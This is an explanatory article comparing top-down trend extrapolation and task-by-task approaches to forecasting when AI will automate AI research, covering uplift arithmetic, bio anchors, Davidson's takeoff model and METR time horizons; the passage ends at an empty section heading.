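# Forecasting Automated AI Research: Trend Extrapolation and Task-by-Task Analysis Compared

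## Two ways to forecast when AI will automate AI research

Forecasts of automated AI research estimate when AI systems will be able to do the work that now goes into building better AI systems. Governments, researchers and AI companies are interested because such a system can help build its own successor. Some forecasters take a trend that has held for years, such as the growth of computing power or benchmark scores, and extend it to the point where they expect research to run without people. Others examine which tasks AI research involves, which of them AI can do, and how much faster people complete them with AI's help. The two approaches have produced quite different results, partly because forecasters really disagree and partly because they measure different things under similar names.

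### The work of an AI researcher

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training, the process in which a model learns from data on large clusters of chips. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. They write code to test the idea on a small model, wait for the run to finish, work out whether the improvement is real, and decide whether it deserves a bigger, more expensive test. The research group Epoch AI has tried to list all the tasks involved in this work. Its *Toward an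 O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty, from catching faults in a training run to deciding whether to scale up a training recipe.

AI now does much of the engineering. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Claude also does well at experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks for a faster version. Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, made the code about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The comparison with a human is more useful than the multiples themselves, which depend on how slow the starting code is. Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and its own staff in choosing the goals. People in the field call this skill research taste, which means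 knowing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them.

"AI does AI research" can mean several things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call research automatable once AI can, on its own and at the same cost, make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. A lab could reach that point and still employ researchers, because adoption is slow or regulators require it. AI can also do part of the work long before then. The automated share is the fraction of research work that AI does, weighted by the human time the work used to take. Claude writes 80% of merged code, but the automated share is far below 80% because researchers also spend time planning, reading results and talking to each other.

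### Extending a trend, or taking the job apart

A top-down forecast extends an aggregate trend to a threshold that the forecaster equates with automated research. One popular trend is the growth in AI time horizons, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons doubled roughly every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend holds, by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take a human expert several months, as long as many AI research projects last.

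Forecasters extend other aggregate measures in the same way. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. These trends have long records and produce dates, but the dates depend heavily on which part of the record the forecaster extends. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. For time horizons, using the seven-month doubling time instead of the three-month one more than doubles the predicted wait for the same threshold.

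A bottom-up analysis starts from the separate tasks of AI research, or from measurements of people doing them with and without AI. Chan and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic, where the share of R&D work that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This share measures the automation of AI research much more directly than a benchmark score does. But the data cover only one company and five months, and they yield a date for full automation only if someone extrapolates them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading research there by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

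Epoch AI objects that top-down forecasts extend whatever is easiest to measure. Nobody knows how much effective compute it takes to match a top researcher, so forecasters set the threshold largely by intuition. An AI that can fine-tune a small language model may also be far from able to coordinate five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success. A list of tasks helps show which parts of the job a rising score covers. But the list describes how humans do research now, and Epoch AI concedes that AI might make progress in completely different ways.

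### Why the answer matters

Much of the interest in these forecasts comes from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI-run research makes AI progress accelerate even without faster growth in compute. Chan and colleagues describe years of advances compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, so the two groups can disagree about how likely an "intelligence explosion" is while expecting the same future. In an official assessment, the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and they give AI speeding up AI research as an example of what could cause the acceleration.

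The argument is that once a lab has an AI as good as its researchers, it can run many copies of it. To estimate how many, Chan and colleagues start with the text that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day, which is on the order of 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day, so the chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier labs employ thousands today. The AI researchers would then build a better AI, which would do research better still. Labs could use improved software almost at once because, unlike improved chips, it doesn't have to be manufactured.

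Automating AI research might not cause an intelligence explosion, although the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show that ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or that a scarce input may limit progress. Chan and colleagues list four such frictions: diminishing returns, the need for computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. A forecast therefore needs to estimate how much automation would speed up AI progress and whether that speedup would cause further speedups, as well as when AI research will be automated.

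### Five steps from capability to pace

Five steps lie between a more capable model and faster AI progress:

1. Capability to automated tasks. A better model can do more of the tasks that make up research.
2. Automated tasks to labour uplift. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it.
3. Labour and experiment compute to research effort. Experiment compute is the computing power a lab spends on testing ideas, as distinct from final training runs and serving customers.
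4. Research effort to software progress, meaning improvement in what a fixed amount of compute can achieve, through better algorithms, data and training methods.
5. Software progress and training compute to the overall pace of progress: the rate at which model capabilities improve, as a multiple of an earlier rate.

The two kinds of forecast rely on measurements from different parts of this chain. The ECI and the time horizon measure capability, where the chain begins, and their growth over time measures the pace, where it ends. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main result as a pace, which Mowshowitz reports as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Task lists, surveys and trials measure the middle of the chain, mainly the automated share and labour uplift. A top-down forecaster can skip this middle part, but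 doesn't learn why the trend holds or what might break it. A bottom-up analyst knows more about the middle, but needs several more steps to estimate the pace.

Those steps are hard to estimate. In a July note for METR (2026), two economists who worked on the paper on recursive self-improvement call the effect of model capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model. That relationship covers the first four steps of the list. Some of these steps have simple formulas, though, which one example with figures chosen for easy arithmetic can illustrate.

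### From automated tasks to labour uplift

Amdahl's law comes from computing, where engineers use it to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. The part they leave alone sets the limit. In research, if AI does a fraction f of the work and those tasks take almost no time, people are left with the remaining 1 − f, and

labour uplift = 1 / (1 − f).

If AI does 75% of a lab's work, the researchers spend their time on the other 25%, so they finish in one hour what used to take four, a labour uplift of 4x.

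This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that people spend "almost no time" on the tasks AI does. If they still spend a tenth of the old time checking and correcting that work, the uplift drops from 4x to 1 / (0.25 + 0.075), or about 3.1x. Anthropic has already run into a version of this problem. As Claude produced more code, human code review became the new bottleneck. The uplift also grows much faster as the automated share approaches 100%. A rise in that share from 50% to 75% takes the uplift from 2x to 4x, but a rise from 90% to 99% takes it from 10x to 100x. Two forecasters who agree about 90% of tasks can therefore still predict uplifts that differ by a factor of ten.

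People also use "uplift" loosely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt separates labour uplift as defined above from several similar measures. A lab with four times as many staff gains less than one whose staff all work four times as fast. Asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI overstates uplift, because people with AI do things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes to a class of errors at Anthropic, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a human four years. Nobody would have done this work without Claude, so the company did not gain four years of research. Estimates can differ widely depending on the definition. The median respondent in an Anthropic poll of March 2026 reported about 4x as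 much output with Mythos Preview as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway, while Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for labour uplift at the company was about 1.55x.

### From labour uplift to research effort

Researchers who work four times as fast still have to wait for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the dependence as mutual: researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and the chips are no use unless somebody has an idea worth testing. Economists often describe two inputs of this kind with the Cobb-Douglas formula:

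research effort = labour^a × compute^b.

Labour and compute are multiples of their starting levels, and a and b add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the effort. Greenblatt sets a at 0.55 and b at 0.45. In the imaginary lab, labour has gone up 4x and experiment compute has not changed, so research effort rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1x. If experiment compute had also quadrupled, effort would have risen 4x.

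Greenblatt acknowledges that the exponents are a judgement, and calls 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, as well as 0.3 and 0.7. The same 4x uplift would raise research effort by 2.6x with the first pair and by 1.5x with the second.

A second uncertainty concerns the shape of the formula. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, explains it with shoes and spreads. Left and right shoes have an elasticity near zero: extra left shoes are worthless without right ones. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, since more of either will do. Amdahl's law is the shoe case applied to tasks, because no amount of finished work on one task makes up for a missing piece of another. In the Cobb-Douglas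 formula the elasticity is exactly 1. A more general formula lets it take any value, which economists write as σ:

research effort = [a × labour^ρ + b × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is 0.5, so that researchers and chips substitute poorly for each other, and the weights are Greenblatt's 0.55 and 0.45, the 4x labour uplift raises research effort by 1.7x, close to the 2.1x that Cobb-Douglas gave. At an uplift of 100x, however, Cobb-Douglas gives 12.6x, while the formula with σ at 0.5 gives only 2.2x, which is close to its maximum however fast the researchers become. Two people can therefore agree almost completely about a lab today and hold opposite views about full automation. Greenblatt trusts the Cobb-Douglas version only for increases below about 30x. Data have not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues discuss one attempt to estimate the elasticity between research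 labour and experiment compute, which they describe as inconclusive.

### From research effort to overall pace

Greenblatt treats the rate of software progress as proportional to effort at any given moment, so 2.1x the effort makes software improve 2.1x as fast. Diminishing returns complicate this over time. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year, and they assume that research inputs also roughly tripled each year. In such a model, a lab needs ever more effort just to keep its pace, and a single jump in effort raises the pace only temporarily. For acceleration to sustain itself, AI must be able to supply the growing effort on its own.

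Labs make progress by training on more chips each year as well as by improving software, and faster researchers don't directly speed up the growth in chips. If software and training compute each supply half of the growth in effective compute, the overall pace in the imaginary lab is 0.5 × 2.1 + 0.5 × 1, or about 1.6x.

Half is a reasonable round figure for software's share of growth. Software gains and training compute multiply together, so each one's share is its share of the logarithm of total growth. In their survey of evidence, Cunningham and colleagues give growth rates of threefold a year for software and four to five times a year for training compute, which make software's share a little over 40%. They also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for software that counts every part of the process, which would make the share about 60%. Greenblatt assumes two-thirds, and so gets 1.75x from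 the same 4x uplift.

A pace of 1.6x is something a benchmark index could register. The ECI rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, by about 15 points for every tenfold increase on the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. A lab moving at 1.6x would gain in twelve months the points that used to take it about nineteen. Here is the same calculation for other automated shares, with experiment compute and the growth of training compute unchanged:

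| Automated share | Labour uplift | Research effort | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 75% | 4x | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| 90% | 10x | 3.5x | 2.3x |
| 95% | 20x | 5.2x | 3.1x |

On these assumptions, the pace doubles only when AI does about 86% of the work. METR's Ajeya Cotra has done the reverse calculation for Anthropic, starting from a measured pace and working out the labour uplift that would explain it.

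The imaginary lab could announce that AI does 75% of its research, that its researchers work as if they were four times faster, or that its progress has sped up 1.6x. All three statements describe the same situation, but if they appeared in separate documents, one would suggest near-full automation and another a modest improvement. Two estimates from 2026 seem to conflict in a similar way. In April, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. In July, Kwa estimated that AI had raised the output of Anthropic's researchers by more than 2x, with the simplest model giving 2.83x. Kwa explained that the two estimates probably concern different quantities. With Greenblatt's exponents, an uplift of 2.83x speeds up research by only 1.77x, even before accounting for the part of progress that comes from larger training runs.

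## Forecasts from computing power

The simplest forecasts of automated research skip most of those steps. A forecaster guesses how much computing power it takes to train an AI that can do the work, then estimates when somebody will have that much. People made forecasts this way decades before anyone could measure labour uplift. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), all three based their forecasts on the number of operations per second that a human brain performs.

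### The brain as a yardstick

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a machine with the brain's abilities, which is far more than it takes to run one. Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced AI at the time, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

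Cotra averaged several guesses, known as biological anchors. One is the total computation done by the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history. Others are based on how much training a neural network about as powerful as a human brain would need. The amount depends on whether the network can learn from tasks that take seconds of thought or needs tasks that take weeks or years. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra spread 90% of the probability across the anchors and gave 10% to the possibility that all of them were far too low.

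The other half of the forecast is how fast compute grows. Cotra multiplied three trends: spending on training, the computation a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms. The median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, was about 2050. *Biological Anchors*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also reports the forecast's 10% chance by 2031.

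That median now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because Cotra underestimated one of the growth rates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 follow-up from Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's inputs with later measurements. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Reaching 10^36 FLOP, thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond GPT-3, would take 23 years at the expected rate and less than 13 at the measured one.

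Cotra's forecasts for spending and chip prices were close, but Cotra greatly underestimated progress in algorithms, which improved about 200% a year instead of 30%. The estimate relied mainly on one paper, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a system nobody has built. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains. Cotra had acknowledged that the estimate of algorithmic progress had the least work behind it of any part of the model.

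### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's forecast left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research before reaching the threshold. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) includes it. Its endpoint is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can readily perform almost all cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from using it and could adapt their work to it within a year. Takeoff is the time between AI that could automate 20% of these tasks and AI that could automate 100%.

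The calculation starts with the compute needed for full automation. Davidson's best guess, which relies on Cotra's anchors, is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson then estimates how much more effective compute full automation takes than 20% automation. He uses a gap of four orders of magnitude, which puts 20% automation at 10^32 FLOP, but finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

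Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. The relationship between human brain size and IQ suggests about two orders, but this estimate requires extrapolating from a brain 10% bigger to one ten times bigger. The gap would exceed five orders if the last tasks to be automated require training on month-long problems and the early ones don't. It would be smaller if firms find it so awkward to automate part of a job that AI becomes useful only when it can do nearly all of it, which may be the case.

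Davidson then estimates how fast developers cross the gap. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software quality, computation per dollar and dollars spent, so their growth rates add. With people doing all the research, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once the largest run uses the largest share of the world's chips it can. A simple calculation on this basis gives eight years to cross the gap, while the full model, which includes more bottlenecks, gives twelve.

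Automation shortens this. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in research. By Amdahl's law, that alone doubles output. But the AIs also produce far more on their half than people ever did, and Davidson assumes that plenty of one kind of work partly makes up for a shortage of another. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, research output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ),

where f is the automated share and ρ measures substitutability, as before. Davidson guesses ρ = −0.5, an elasticity of about 0.67, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies output by somewhere between 2 and 8, depending on how many AIs are running, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64. Davidson applies the same logic to chip design and to the wider economy, whose growth pays for bigger training runs. A shortage of compute for experiments can hold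 software research back.

At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, the share of tasks AI can automate at that level, and the resulting speedup in research. It then updates software, chips and spending for the next step. With Davidson's best guesses as inputs, the twelve years shrink to five. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, in which the median date for full automation was 2043. For software and hardware research, the median time from 20% to 100% automation was 4.3 years, with a tenth of runs below 1.6 years and a tenth above 14.6.

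If the requirement for full automation is fixed, widening the gap slows takeoff but brings full automation sooner. For example, if full automation takes 10^36 FLOP and the gap grows from four orders of magnitude to six, AI reaches 20% automation at 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^32. Takeoff is slower because there is further to go, but it starts earlier, and full automation arrives sooner because partly capable AI has spent more years helping with the research. With a narrow gap, AI helps little until late and then takes over quickly. So for a given requirement, early signs that AI is useful in research point to a slower takeoff that finishes earlier.

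### Situational Awareness and GATE

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much simpler forecast in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner estimated that more compute and better algorithms each contributed roughly half an order of magnitude of growth a year, with further gains from giving models tools and letting them work as agents. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and argued that another jump of the same size by 2027 could plausibly produce an AI able to do an AI researcher's work.

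One order of magnitude a year is very close to the 10.7x measured later. The threshold is much less well supported, because school years are an imprecise scale for AI and the compute figures don't show that the next jump ends at "researcher". Still, Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, which starts from the work Claude does, also points to 2027.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) instead adds more economics. Davidson had to assume how quickly investment would rise once the world noticed AI's potential, and calls those assumptions "hacky". In GATE, investors weigh the cost of more chips and research against the output they expect from automation, so the model calculates investment. More automation raises output, which can pay for further investment. METR (2026) notes that its own simpler model leaves out this feedback from the wider economy, which GATE tracks. *AI Futures Timelines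 and Takeoff Model* points out that GATE still uses Cotra's method for the AGI threshold.

### Tasks without task data

These models describe AI progress in terms of tasks, but they aren't based on a study of actual tasks. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, but his model has no list of research tasks and no record of which ones AI can do. It assumes that AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and 100% at 10^36, and draws a curve through those two points. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson concedes that quantities like the share of tasks AI can perform are mostly "not straightforwardly measurable".

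By 2026 forecasters were still assuming the curve. In February METR published a model with eight parameters, which it describes as "basically educated guesses". It sets

automated share = 1 / (1 + (H / E)^v),

where E is effective compute, H is the level at which AI can automate half of AI research, and v controls how quickly the share rises. METR put the share in January 2026 at 25% to 50%. The uncertainty about v is enormous. Going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, on METR's range. By the same formula, going from 50% to 99% takes somewhere between 1,000 times and 240 million times as much. If effective compute kept growing at the model's starting rate of 13x a year, that would be a wait of under three years or of seven and a half.

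METR's median date for 99% automation is 2032, but METR doesn't put much weight on the exact year. Its two main uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how the automation of real tasks relates to effective compute. Better data on chips won't resolve the second. METR suggests trials and surveys of people using AI, which compute-based forecasters have not used.

### Compute growth in 2026

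Data on compute itself are much better. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x.

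The training figure is uncertain because Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, as it notes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The same article explains why growth may slow. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023, and the leading labs have outpaced the industry by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share were 20% and they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. Davidson's 2023 model includes a similar slowdown, but it is based on the share of chips used in a single training run.

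Longer training runs may stop adding to compute growth even sooner. They have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that frontier labs will reach around 2027 on current trends. Labs could compensate by using more chips at once. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. These limits don't imply that compute growth is about to stop, but the 5x trend can continue into the 2030s only if the chip industry becomes much larger or AI has already started to transform the economy.

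### Why not just look at what AI can do?

The best argument against forecasting from what AI can do today, rather than from brains and FLOP, is in Erdil (2025), *What AI can currently do is not the story*, which reviews earlier attempts. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come in twenty years, and extrapolated that human-level AI was a century or more away. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on programmers specifying the rules, which deep learning soon made false. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do leaves out programming, mathematics and answering questions.

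These forecasters all made the mistake of picturing future AI as a better version of the AI they had, so they missed whole categories of work. For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil prefers to start from what the brain needs. The brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which adds up to about 10^24 by the age of 30. Around 2023, labs began training models with more compute than that, and on most tasks they also have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil treats finding one as a search that takes an unknown amount of compute, and estimates at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

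Erdil's account of the history is persuasive, but Moravec also reasoned from the brain, and his forecast for 2010 was wrong. Erdil also accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks AI can already do passably. This matters more now than in March 2025, because AI has since taken over much of the engineering at frontier labs. Erdil's argument is still persuasive for work like choosing research directions, where AI's weak performance today may be a poor guide to its performance in three years.

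Compute-based forecasts also have a decent record once the inputs are right. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measured growth rates, which were faster, and got AGI in about 2030. Crox also lowered the amount of compute needed for full automation.

### The threshold is still a guess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, didn't trust Cotra's anchors as a guide to how much compute AGI needs. He also expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, but according to Astral Codex Ten, none had done so by 2026. The oddest anchors also matter little to the result. The very high and very low ones cancel out, and using only the anchors based on a human brain and tasks lasting hours to days barely changes it.

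The average of the anchors could still be wrong, and Davidson's comparison shows how much such an error would matter. Cotra's method gives dates for transformative AI, which is somewhat less demanding than full automation.

| Compute to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Gap from 20% to 100% | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 1,000x | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 10,000x | 2050 | 2044 |
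| 10^39 FLOP | 1,000,000x | 2062 | 2050 |

Faster growth in effective compute has made the forecast date less sensitive to the threshold. At about tenfold growth a year, an error of one order of magnitude in the threshold shifts the date by about a year, compared with nearly two at the rate Cotra expected. But Davidson's range for the gap, one to eight orders of magnitude, still implies a wait of one to eight years before counting any help from AI, enough to account for the difference between a forecast of 2028 for automated research and one of 2035.

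Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's report, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defends its method only as a way to narrow the range of plausible dates. That is a fair use of the method, and probably the best one. To get a sharper date, forecasters need a threshold based more directly on the work being automated. For example, the AI Futures Model still calculates in effective compute, but METR explains that the model uses the length of the tasks AI can complete to set the level needed to automate coding.

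## METR's time-horizon trend and what its tasks leave out

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in human working time, so a forecaster can ask when AI will complete tasks as long as a research project. A week of skilled work is much easier to picture than what 10^36 FLOP of training would let an AI do. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI Futures Model, called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

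### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and reported that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the procedure in detail in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 software tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR typically times about four software engineers on a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. For 29% of tasks, METR has no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, and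 uses an expert's estimate instead. Each AI then attempts the tasks on its own, usually several times, and either passes or fails each attempt.

METR fits a logistic curve to each AI's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t),

where t is the human time and p is the AI's chance of success. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and each doubling of t lowers the logarithm of the odds by β. METR picks the α and β that best fit the AI's passes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even.

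Suppose an AI completes 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, half of those that take an hour and 20% of those that take four hours. A curve on which the odds halve whenever the task length doubles fits these results exactly:

| Human time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
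| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes people an hour. METR ignores how long the AI takes, so the figure doesn't mean that the AI can work for an hour. The result applies only to tasks like those in METR's suite, so it also doesn't mean that the AI can do half of everything people do in an hour.

### From minutes to a working week

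METR's original doubling time of seven months describes the trend since 2019, but the 2025 paper also reported early signs that it was shrinking to four months. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. With the new suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the most recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

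GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out weeks later with a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

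The figures for these later models are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval is 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview, so the second interval lies entirely within the first. Cotra explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would take on them. When an AI passes nearly every task, METR also has little evidence about where it would start to fail.

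The growth rate is much better established than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The remaining worry is that METR may have recruited better engineers for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

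Even if tasks were timed perfectly, equal proportional increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons may have required little improvement in the AIs. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but a forecaster who extends it assumes that future doublings will be about as hard as past ones.

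### The November 2026 update

METR has been running out of tasks that are hard enough. Most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) from February describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated too. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. That assessment is therefore less independent than one in which METR itself times people and scores the AI.

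On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update extends the task suite with more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. It also includes a new capability index, MCI, alongside the time horizon.

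The horizon is still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage by The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. This fits the earlier measurements well, since going from Opus 4.5's five hours to 40 hours takes three doublings, or about eleven months at that rate, and roughly that much time had passed. At the original seven-month rate, AI would not have reached a 40-hour horizon until the second half of 2027.

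METR's newer tasks also test judgement, where AI did much worse. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Expert ratings on a scale with a few grades can show that models have improved, but they don't give a doubling time to extrapolate.

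Even the measures that do give a growth rate don't always agree. OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, show a break in the trend that doesn't appear in the ECI or METR's MCI. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If this hypothesis is right, perplexity is an incomplete guide to what a model can do when it works through a problem at length, and forecasters who extend the perplexity trend could misjudge how fast AI is approaching automated research.

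### Work that is easy to check

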